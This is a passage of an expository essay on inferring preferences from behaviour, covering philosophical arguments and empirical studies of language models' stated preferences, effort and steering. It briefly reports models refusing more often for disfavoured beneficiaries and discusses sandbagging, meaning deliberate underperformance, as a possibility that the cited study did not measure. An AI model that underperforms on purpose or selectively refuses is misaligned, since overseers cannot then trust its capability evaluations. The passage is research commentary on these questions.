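Another approach is to ask for the belief and record the choice separately. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models. Each model read descriptions of patients and estimated how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. Separately, it was asked to diagnose the patient, and could defer by answering that it was unable to decide. The cases came from two public datasets, on heart disease and diabetes, and from two models of childhood illness that clinicians had specified.

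The researchers assumed that each decision has an expected cost. If p is the stated probability of illness, the costs are

diagnose the illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
rule it out: p × cost of a missed illness
defer: cost of deferring

They then used the logit rule to find the costs that best fitted each model's decisions. As with the commuter's weights, only the ratios are meaningful. Suppose a missed illness costs four times as much as a false alarm, and deferring costs half as much as a false alarm. For a patient with a 30% chance of illness, diagnosing costs 0.7, ruling the illness out costs 1.2 and deferring costs 0.5, so the model should usually defer. If the model based its decision on an estimate of 60% instead, diagnosing would cost only 0.4, and deferring would look like a mistake or a sign that deferring costs less than we supposed.

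The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the option with the lowest expected cost, given the model's probabilities and different sets of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own probability in the question and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it stated | Fitted costs, with its probability in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
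| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 24.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 58.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

The fitted costs describe most of the decisions, but a high score can be easy to get. In some conditions the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero fits that behaviour very well whatever the models' probabilities are. The perfect score of GPT-5 with high reasoning is also weaker evidence of weighing costs than it seems, because any set of costs in this scheme amounts to two cut-offs. In the example above, the model should diagnose the illness if its probability is above 50%, rule it out below 12.5% and defer in between. A model that applied those cut-offs as a rule of thumb would also score 100%.

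The models' stated costs described their decisions much less well, and the models often exaggerated the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models are poor at reporting what they are optimising. But in their general question, they asked what the costs *should* be in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A doctor could also answer that question sincerely and decide differently in the clinic. So part of the gap may be between what the models recommend and what they do, although they did little better when asked about a specific patient.

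These results depend on whether the stated probabilities are the ones behind the decisions. Adding random noise that shifted them by about 10% changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5%. This suggests that random misreporting matters little, but a model that halved every probability would mislead the researchers in the same way as the commuter. A more relevant check is whether knowing if the patient was really ill helps to predict the decision, even after allowing for the stated probability. If it does, the decision used information that the stated probability left out. By this standard, the plain question produced better probabilities for three of the four models than a question that also listed the costs.

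The researchers also tried to change one component at a time. When they told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, though some overshot and some moved the wrong way. The researchers predicted how much each instruction would reduce losses if the model fully adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted after the instruction, but those costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

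When given accurate probabilities, the models also acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty. If the probabilities had changed only the models' beliefs, the old penalties and the new probabilities should have predicted the improvement. But the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, compared with 0.75 when the researchers let the penalties change as well.

The commuter's forecast could have a similar side effect by making her think about getting wet. A tester can check for this on mornings when it is already raining hard and she is sure she will get wet. She learns nothing new from a forecast of rain then, so if it still makes her cycle less, it is changing something other than her belief.

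### Planners and rewards

Yamin and colleagues assumed that the models choose cheaper options more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without any such assumption. They divide whatever produces behaviour into two parts. The reward R is a utility function, and the planner p is the process that turns a reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy π, a list of what the person would do in every possible state:

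p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the commuter always cycles when it is dry and always takes the bus when it is wet. At least three combinations of planner and reward match this policy:

- She likes quick, dry journeys and chooses the best option.
- She likes slow, wet journeys and chooses the worst option by her own standards.
- She has no preferences and follows a fixed rule, "bike if dry, bus if wet".

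To see why the second one works, take the earlier utilities and reverse their signs, so that a dry ride is worth −10, a wet ride 10 and the bus 0. On a dry morning the worst option is to cycle, and on a wet morning it is to take the bus. This works for any planner. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Any reward will match her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. A longer record of her behaviour doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her entire policy, so all the matching pairs predict the same behaviour in every state. They differ in the preferences they assign to her, and this affects how others would treat her. A friend who accepted the second reading would hide her umbrella to please her.

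Behaviour alone can't show what proportion of behaviour preferences account for. Her behaviour fits both the first reading, in which her preferences and the weather determine everything she does, and the third, in which her preferences determine nothing, so the share could be 100% or zero.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They argue as follows:

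1. Anyone who has a matching pair can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward. This takes very little extra code, so no matching pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some trivial pairs take only a little more code than the policy. One joins a planner that ignores rewards to a reward of zero. Another joins a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward to a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
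3. These trivial pairs are therefore about as simple as any matching pair can be.
4. The pair that most people would consider reasonable has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. It is probably more complicated.
5. Reversing the signs of the reasonable pair adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't rule out the opposite preferences.

The trivial reward in step 2 makes the explanation of the commuter's bus rides circular again.

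The first three steps and the last can be proved if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the experiment in which digits from people's social security numbers influenced their bids. A full account of a bidder's preferences would have to include how far the number shifted each bid and why it affected bids on some products more than others.

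People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais gambles and found that they differed over which answers were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who takes the certain million may have a preference for certainty or may have misjudged small probabilities, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

### Three replies

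Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that we need assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want. The logit rule is one such assumption. It excludes the commuter who always picks the worst option, but it handles repeated mistakes badly. If a commuter forgets her waterproofs every Monday, then under the rule, her getting soaked is evidence that she doesn't mind rain.

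In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong goes further and argues that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation rather than a fact about the world. He thinks it feels like a fact because evolution has given people similar ways of interpreting each other. He was responding to a reader, Veedrac, who objected that a person who competently pursues something good is physically different from one who incompetently pursues something bad. If Veedrac is right, evidence about how people make a choice could distinguish the two people.

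Armstrong and Mindermann themselves allow for this possibility, with an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only a very unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob is playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might find that it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or that it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%.

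This is probably the strongest reply for anyone who wants to know what causes behaviour, because the two procedures respond to different changes. If Bob starts to look nervous, only the second Alice should change her mind. But to read preferences directly off a procedure, we have to know what its parts stand for, and neurons aren't labelled. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless we also had a method for translating the brain's state into beliefs, preferences and biases.

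The remaining reply is to observe the system in more varied environments. This works well if we already know the planner. If we know that a commuter chooses rationally, for example, we can give her good waterproofs and see how much of her dislike of wet mornings is about getting wet. If we don't know the planner, this test can't distinguish the original pair from the reversed one, because both predict the same behaviour. More varied environments do make the fixed rule harder to maintain, though. "Bike if dry, bus if wet" no longer predicts her choices once she has waterproofs, so the rule has to be extended to cover them, then bus lanes, then ticket prices. The shortest way to write such a rule may be to weigh time against discomfort, and then it is unclear what it would mean to deny that the rule contains a preference.

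Researchers can also learn the planner from tasks where they know the reward. For example, they might have the commuter play games for cash prizes and record her typical mistakes. To apply the results to her commute, they must assume that she wants the money and that she makes similar mistakes on her way to work. Some studies estimate preferences and errors jointly across several games.

### Abilities, thermostats and a rolling ball

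Preference and ability are easier to separate when they depend on different parts of a system. In a heating system, the thermostat's setting plays the role of a preference, and the boiler provides the ability. Turning the thermostat from 16 to 21 degrees changes the target temperature but not the boiler.

Suppose we can't see the dial and the room stays at 16 degrees on a day when it is 4 degrees outside. The dial may be set to 16, or it may be set to 21 with a boiler that can keep the room only 12 degrees warmer than the air outside. We can find out which by waiting for a day when it is 10 degrees outside. The room will stay at 16 if the dial is set to 16, but it will warm up to 21 if the boiler was the limit. In general, a limit on ability should stop mattering when the task gets easier, while a preference should remain.

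One proposal in agent foundations holds that a ball on a hill literally has preferences. On this account, the ball's roundness expresses a preference for rolling, the ball and gravity together prefer going downhill, and only the ball, gravity and the hill together prefer the particular spot at the bottom. The proposal suggests that, in the ball's case, the preference for rolling downhill and the ability to do so may be the same thing. The two would be distinct only in systems with more symbolic parts, where a small change can redirect the behaviour without altering the rest of the mechanism.

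The question is a good one, especially for neural networks, where nobody knows in advance which part corresponds to the dial. But crediting the ball with a preference should help us predict something. We could put a dip in the hillside, with lower ground beyond it, and release the ball from rest 50 centimetres above the floor of the dip. If we ignore friction, physics predicts that the ball will roll over a far lip 40 centimetres high but not one 60 centimetres high. A preference for the bottom of the hill is the same in both cases, so to predict the difference we have to add that the ball lacks the ability to clear the higher lip. We can work out that ability only from the ball's height and energy, which is the physics we were trying to do without.

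If a hiker on the same hill wants to reach the village at the bottom, we can predict, without knowing anything about her muscles, that she will climb out of the dip or walk around it. We could also redirect her by telling her that the village pub has closed, which wouldn't change her ability to walk. To redirect the ball, we would have to change its shape, the slope or gravity, and each of these changes would also affect what it can do.

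### The intentional stance

The comparison between the ball and the hiker draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. We take the physical stance when we predict what it will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett thinks we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

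*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of several systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is much shorter and predicts a great deal.

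Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's movements, each with a prior probability of one half. A device follows a rule that maps what it has just observed and done to its next move. An agent heads for a goal, with some rate of error. By Bayes' theorem,

P(agent | movements) = P(movements | agent) / [P(movements | agent) + P(movements | device)]

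They applied it to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules used only the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. The possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. The odds still favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a goal can be detected despite mistakes if it is hard to reach by accident.

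In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. A model that allowed only one goal predicted this worse than the device model did, but a model that allowed occasional changes of goal predicted it far better than either. A tester who assumes that preferences are fixed could therefore conclude that a system has none when in fact its priorities change.

The test can only compare the explanations it includes. When the triangle moved at random, the test gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither explanation fitted well. A triangle heading reliably for a corner not listed as a possible goal might also look like a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions. They also note that if every possible program counts as a device, we can describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount of code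 to do the agent's planning. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point about simplicity. The grid test avoids this problem by allowing only short-sighted devices and agents that mostly move towards their goals, which are in effect normative assumptions.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics could be those of something that updates beliefs about hidden facts and acts optimally on them, rather than comparing predictions. Passing this test shows that the system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals, which is a weaker result than showing that this interpretation predicts better. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) use states that combine belief-like and desire-like features. This might be attractive in cases like the commuter's grey mornings, when her choices determine only the product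 of a belief and a dislike, not either one separately.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Dennett's idea also allows for degrees, because a goal can predict behaviour slightly or very well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They fit a Boltzmann rule to the behaviour, choose the β that predicts it best, and calculate

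score = average log-probability of the actions under the fitted rule − average log-probability under random choice

One of their examples is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. With the utilities used earlier, the commuter also scores 0.19, because she takes the better option on 80% of mornings in either kind of weather. Multiplying the utilities by a constant leaves the score unchanged. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

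A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The measure shows that the cheese affects the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse wants it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. This gives the natural answer for the mouse, but it assumes that systems tend to get what they want, which is not true of the reversed planner.

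The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score for the goal of performing those actions, so the researchers advise measuring goals by their results in the world. The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. In a grid where an agent had to reach a target near a cliff, a perfect agent's score fell as the researchers enlarged the target, because more policies would have succeeded by luck.

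A low score can mean that the system lacks a goal or the ability to pursue it. A hungry mouse with a blocked nose that can't see the cheese will go left or right at random and score zero. Clearing its nose should raise the score if it wants cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for language models, whose consistent failures may come from limited ability. It therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes, which try to read information from a model's internal activity. If a probe found that a model represented its target's location but the model still went the wrong way, ignorance of the location would be a less likely explanation. The probe would not show that the model wanted to get there, because a system can represent a location without using it to decide where to go.

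## Testing whether measured preferences drive other behaviour

A system can rank outcomes consistently but use the ranking only to answer questions about it. To find out whether a preference also affects the system's other behaviour, a tester measures it in one task and uses it to predict behaviour in another. The tester then changes the preference, or what the system stands to gain, and checks whether the behaviour changes too.

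### From choices to other conduct

The commuter's bus and bicycle rides implied that avoiding a soaking is worth 20 minutes to her. Suppose her choices between fast and slow trains imply that a minute is worth 20p. Good waterproofs would make cycling on a wet morning 10 minutes, or £2, better for her than taking the bus, instead of 10 minutes worse. Over a year with 50 wet mornings, this comes to £100. If we ignore the randomness in her choices, she should buy waterproofs that last a year if they cost £60 but not if they cost £150.

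Her record contains no purchases of clothes, so correctly predicting that she would buy waterproofs would be better evidence than correctly predicting another bus ride. It still wouldn't show that her dislike of rain made her buy them. A friend who hates cycling in the rain might have put her off it and also persuaded her to buy the waterproofs.

An experiment can rule out the friend as the explanation. A researcher could take a group of similar commuters and randomly assign half of them to ride in the rain with an experienced cyclist until they mind it less, then compare what the two groups buy. The researcher has to measure their dislike of riding in the rain again afterwards, because if it hasn't changed, unchanged purchases don't show whether it affects what people buy. The rides might also teach people where to find cheap waterproofs, which would affect what they buy whether or not they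 mind the rain less.

Alternatively, the researcher can leave the preference unchanged and vary what is at stake. Suppose the commuter's employer wants staff to fill in a long questionnaire and offers a prize for careful answers. Some staff can win a month of taxis on wet mornings, and others can win a mug. If the commuter strongly prefers the taxis and this preference affects how hard she works, she should give better answers when the taxis are on offer.

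If her answers are equally good for both prizes, her preference may have no influence on her work, but there are other possible explanations. She may not have noticed the prize or believed it was real. She may already have been doing her best, or the person marking the answers may be unable to tell careful ones from careless ones. The employer can check the last two by asking some staff to take more care. If their marks go up, they had room to improve and the marker can detect it. The marker shouldn't know who was competing for which prize, and the comparison needs enough people to reveal any effect that would matter.

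### What people say and what they do

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies that compared people's attitudes with their behaviour and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.3.

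Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that many of these studies had compared attitudes with actions that did not match them. In their view, a measure of someone's attitude predicts behaviour well only if both involve the same action, target, context and time. In his letter, LaPiere asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had dealt with one friendly couple who were already at the desk with a white companion. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who let them in.

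Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested the rule in 1979. They asked women about their attitudes to birth control in increasingly specific terms, and found out two years later whether the women had used the contraceptive pill.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

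General attitudes predict general patterns of behaviour better than they predict single actions. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman found in 1976 that people's concern for the environment had an average correlation of 0.29 with single actions, such as signing a particular petition, but 0.62 with an index of 14 actions. Similarly, the commuter's love of cycling may predict how far she cycles in a year much better than it predicts what she does next Tuesday.

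The test is less informative, though, when the question very closely matches the behaviour. The answer to "Do you intend to cycle to work tomorrow if it rains?" will predict tomorrow's journey well but explain little, because it almost describes the journey. Predicting whether she buys waterproofs is a harder test, because buying clothes is quite unlike choosing a bus and only a theory about what she wants connects the two.

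### Experiments that changed intentions

The best human evidence on whether such states cause behaviour concerns intentions. A preference ranks options, while an intention commits a person to one of them. The commuter can prefer cycling but intend to take the bus because her bicycle is being repaired. She can also prefer one election result to another without intending to do anything about it. An intention reflects what she believes and what she can do, so it should predict her behaviour better than the preference behind it.

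In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group. In each experiment, the treatment strengthened people's intentions, and the researchers then measured behaviour. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64% of that group. The effect on behaviour was smaller when people had little control over the behaviour or when circumstances favoured habits.

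Random assignment rules out that the treated people were already different. But a treatment can also affect behaviour in ways other than by changing intentions. A leaflet that praises swimming and lists the local pools makes swimming easier as well as more appealing, so 0.36 may overstate the effect of the change in intentions. The effect also varies between behaviours. In 2012, Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau looked only at experiments on physical activity and found an average change of 0.45 in intentions and 0.15 in behaviour.

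If preferences work through intentions, a change in someone's preferences should affect their intentions more than their behaviour. The effect on intentions may also be limited, as when the commuter starts to like cycling but doesn't plan to cycle because they have no bicycle.

### Language models that give advice

Researchers can put the same request to a language model thousands of times and change only a few words, which allows much tighter comparisons than most experiments on people. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the preferences of five leading models from two companies among 72 entities to which a user might donate. The paper doesn't name the models or the entities.

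Two tests measured each model's preferences. The model chose between the entities in all 2,556 pairs five times, and separately ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. They had almost no correlation with alphabetical order, so the models weren't just sorting names.

In new conversations, a simulated user then said they had won $1,000 in the lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. The correlations between the models' advice and their measured preferences were between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

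These correlations are very high, but the preference and donation questions were nearly the same. To measure preferences, the researchers asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and anyone who wants to give good advice about donations will consider that too. A financial adviser who expects one fund to outperform another will recommend it whether or not she cares which fund does better. The models may likewise base their advice on which entity they judge to have more impact, without wanting it to get the money. The results do show that the rankings carry over to new conversations, which matters to users who take the advice.

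The models' refusals are more surprising, because declining to answer is not an obvious way to express a ranking. Here, the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts for lower-ranked entities, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Preferences may have caused this, but a model's training could also have taught it both to rate any controversial entities lower and to avoid recommending them.

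### Reading questions and longer tasks

Slama and colleagues also tested whether models work better for entities they prefer. They used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000, which the user would donate to a named entity. Only the name changed, so a model indifferent to who got the money should have been equally accurate whichever entity was named.

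Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third was less accurate for them. Its correlation of −0.24 on the larger set of questions did not meet the threshold the researchers had preregistered, but its correlation of −0.29 on a smaller set did. The other two showed no significant relationship. The researchers had said beforehand that they would treat an effect in two models as weak evidence of a general pattern.

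The correlation of 0.64 measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises, and the rise was small. That model answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference the researchers put at about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. They could detect such a small effect only because each entity's score was an average over thousands of questions.

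Refusals on these questions followed no common pattern either. One model refused more often when the money would go to an entity it ranked low (a correlation of 0.69), and another refused more often for entities it ranked high (−0.54). When the entity ranked low, the first model was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating. The user was entering the same competition each time, so that objection probably doesn't fully explain the model's refusals.

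For the longer tasks, the models could use tools such as web search. They worked on 53 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking exercises from Cybench, on behalf of their five most preferred and five least preferred entities. The researchers found no significant differences for any model, but each model made only 2,650 attempts on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. If about half the attempts succeeded and each was independent, a difference would have to be about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench to reach two standard errors, so an effect as small as the one on reading questions would have gone unnoticed. Slama and colleagues warn that this part of the study lacked statistical power.

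The reading experiment shows that the beneficiary's name affected some models' accuracy, because the researchers controlled which name appeared. But preference may not explain the effect, since entities that rank high may also be more familiar to a model or make it treat the request as more serious. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and suggest intervening on the preferences themselves.

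Slama and colleagues also published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In the revised abstract on the institute's website, they report the same findings as in the preprint. They add that the differences in reading accuracy were under one percentage point and that they did not directly measure sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

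### Writing for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models on tasks where they could check separately that better work was possible. The models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but not the most advanced models available at the time.

First they fitted each model's utilities to its choices between pairs of outcomes, using the version of Thurstone's model from *Utility Engineering*. The outcomes fell into four categories: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and political policies. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices. The utilities were also almost always higher for saving more members of a group than for saving fewer.

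Then each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. The instructions said the work was part of a competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models saw each pair in both orders and judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome went with which piece.

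The researchers ran three more comparisons as controls. One added an instruction to try as hard as possible. Another told the model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The last excluded refusals and compared a competition that would fund something harmful with one that had no sponsor. The table gives the percentage of non-tied comparisons that the first version won.

| Comparison | First version won | 95% interval |
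|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Instruction to try hard against none | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

The instruction to try hard produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcomes did so in none. Models also wrote incident reports that were about 66 words longer when told to try hard, but the length differed by less than 2 words between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes.

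This null result is informative because the interval is narrow. On Thurstone's scale, where a win rate of 50% is zero, the effect of a preferred outcome is about 4% as large as the effect of the instruction, and the top of its interval is about 12% as large. The judges declared many ties, so only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons had a winner. Counting each tie as half a win would move the result even closer to 50%.

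Zhou and Ackerman also tried tasks with objectively correct answers. On a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no incentive. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, strong encouragement didn't improve scores on those problems either. There is therefore no evidence that the models could have done better on them, so the programming results add little to the writing results.

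### Why the incentives may have failed

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences found by asking models to choose between two outcomes do not motivate the models the way desires motivate animals. The same results could have other causes.

One reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. Also, when models reasoned before answering, they seemed to believe the offer much more often than they doubted it. The evidence from their reasoning is stronger, because a model could write worse after a mention of bioweapons without believing that anyone would fund them, just as a person may write less fluently after reading something disturbing.

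The models might also have believed in the sponsor but doubted that better writing would make them more likely to win. The researchers could test this by stating the odds, for example by telling a model that every essay above a certain standard earns the money.

A ceiling on writing quality is a poor explanation, because the instruction to try hard improved the writing. Zhou and Ackerman also compared high-ranked outcomes with the plain version of the task from their effort experiment. That version, which included an offer to fund a children's hospital, left clear room for improvement, but high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with it.

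The concern about the size of the incentive is harder to dismiss. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were good ones, such as saving one person's life instead of a thousand, and a human writer might do her best in both cases. In 2014, the economist Alex Imas found that people worked harder for charity than for themselves when the stakes were low, but that raising the stakes increased their effort only when they worked for themselves. Zhou and Ackerman had no human comparison group, but they found that models wrote no better with a thousand lives at stake than with nothing at stake, and that larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to larger differences in quality.

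The rational choice model doesn't always predict that a system will try harder for an outcome it values more. If trying harder has no downside, the system should make its greatest effort for any outcome it values at all. In that case, the models should already have been writing as well as they could for the children's hospital, but the instruction to try hard improved their work. Either they weren't making their greatest effort before, or they learned something new from the instruction about what the reader wanted.

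This last possibility fits an explanation that Slama and colleagues suggest for their results. Companies train language models heavily to be helpful, which may lead the models to do every task to roughly the same standard whoever benefits. An instruction to try hard changes that standard because, unlike an offer to save pandas, it describes the work the user wants. Similarly, a professional interpreter may translate equally well for clients she likes and clients she dislikes. If we judged her preferences by the quality of her translations, we would conclude that she had none, but they might be obvious from which jobs she accepts.

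The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that these preferences affect how well the tested models write, but weaker evidence against the idea that preferences influence behaviour in general. To distinguish professionalism like the interpreter's from a real lack of motivation, a researcher could give a model a fixed amount of time to divide as it chooses between two projects that benefit different causes. A model that cares about the causes should spend more time on the project for the cause it ranks higher, even if it does both equally well. The researcher would have to avoid asking which project is more worthwhile, because that would give the experiment the same weakness as the donation advice.

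### Self-reports inside and outside a conversation

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied Ajzen and Fishbein's rule to 11 models by comparing two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, which are meant to describe people across all situations. The other followed Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour and asked about attitudes, intentions and perceived control for one specific behaviour. The paper cites figures showing that, in humans, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviour above 0.20, while intentions correlate with it at about 0.47 on average.

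Four tasks measured the models' risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias. The researchers varied settings such as the system prompt and the randomness of the output, and checked whether each model's self-reports and behaviour rose and fell together.

When a model filled in the specific questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, the average correlation between its answers and its behaviour was 0.40, excluding the implicit bias test. The personality traits predicted almost nothing. The model could still see its earlier answers during the task, though, and answering the questionnaire might have changed its behaviour. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein reported a similar effect in people, who became more likely to buy a car after a survey asked whether they intended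 to.

Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation removes this influence. The table shows the main correlation for each task.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a significantly positive correlation overall. The correlation for sycophancy collapsed because the models' behaviour changed between conversations (−0.02), while their self-reports stayed fairly similar (0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues think the questionnaire had drawn the models towards the behaviour it described. If so, the original correlation reflected the effect of the questions rather than a lasting disposition.

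A self-report can predict behaviour without describing it accurately. In an implicit bias task, models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations, and their behaviour was almost identical between conversations (0.98). A tester could therefore predict more bias from a stronger reported intention to avoid it. The researchers suspect that training shapes both the reports and the associations. If so, persuading a model to report different intentions would not change its associations.

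They tried something similar by having each model play 30 different characters. In most cases this made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations, but no model that had lost the connection between reports and behaviour regained it. For honesty, the connection weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

These questionnaires measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't directly test the utilities in the other experiments. Their results are still a reason to measure preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, as Slama and colleagues did.

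### Changing a model's internal activations

All these experiments leave the preferences themselves alone or try to change them with words. With a language model, researchers can also intervene on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A set of activations at one point in the model forms a long list, h. To find a preference in it, researchers can look for a list of weights w such that the weighted sum w · h predicts how strongly the model favours an option. They can then add a multiple of w to the activations while the model is working:

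h′ = h + αw

This is called steering. If w represents a preference, a positive α should make the model favour the option more, and a negative α less.

A summary of research at MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained such weights to predict which of two tasks the models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. The predictions followed the models' preferences as these changed with the prompt and the situation. Steering Gemma along the same direction changed which task it chose.

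The experiment also included characters with different tastes. Weights trained on the ordinary helpful assistant could predict and steer the choices of an evil character whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the assistant's. This makes it less likely that the direction merely represents wholesome tasks, since it should then have made the wrong predictions for a character who avoids them. It seems to represent something closer to "the option this character would choose".

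Because steering is an intervention, it supports the claim that something along this direction affects which task the model picks. Records of choices can't support that causal claim by themselves. But the effect might occur at a late stage, when the model has already weighed the options and is settling on an answer. Steering would then be like moving the coffee drinker's hand to the tea without changing her taste for coffee. If the direction represents a preference, changing it should also affect other behaviour that the preference is supposed to explain.

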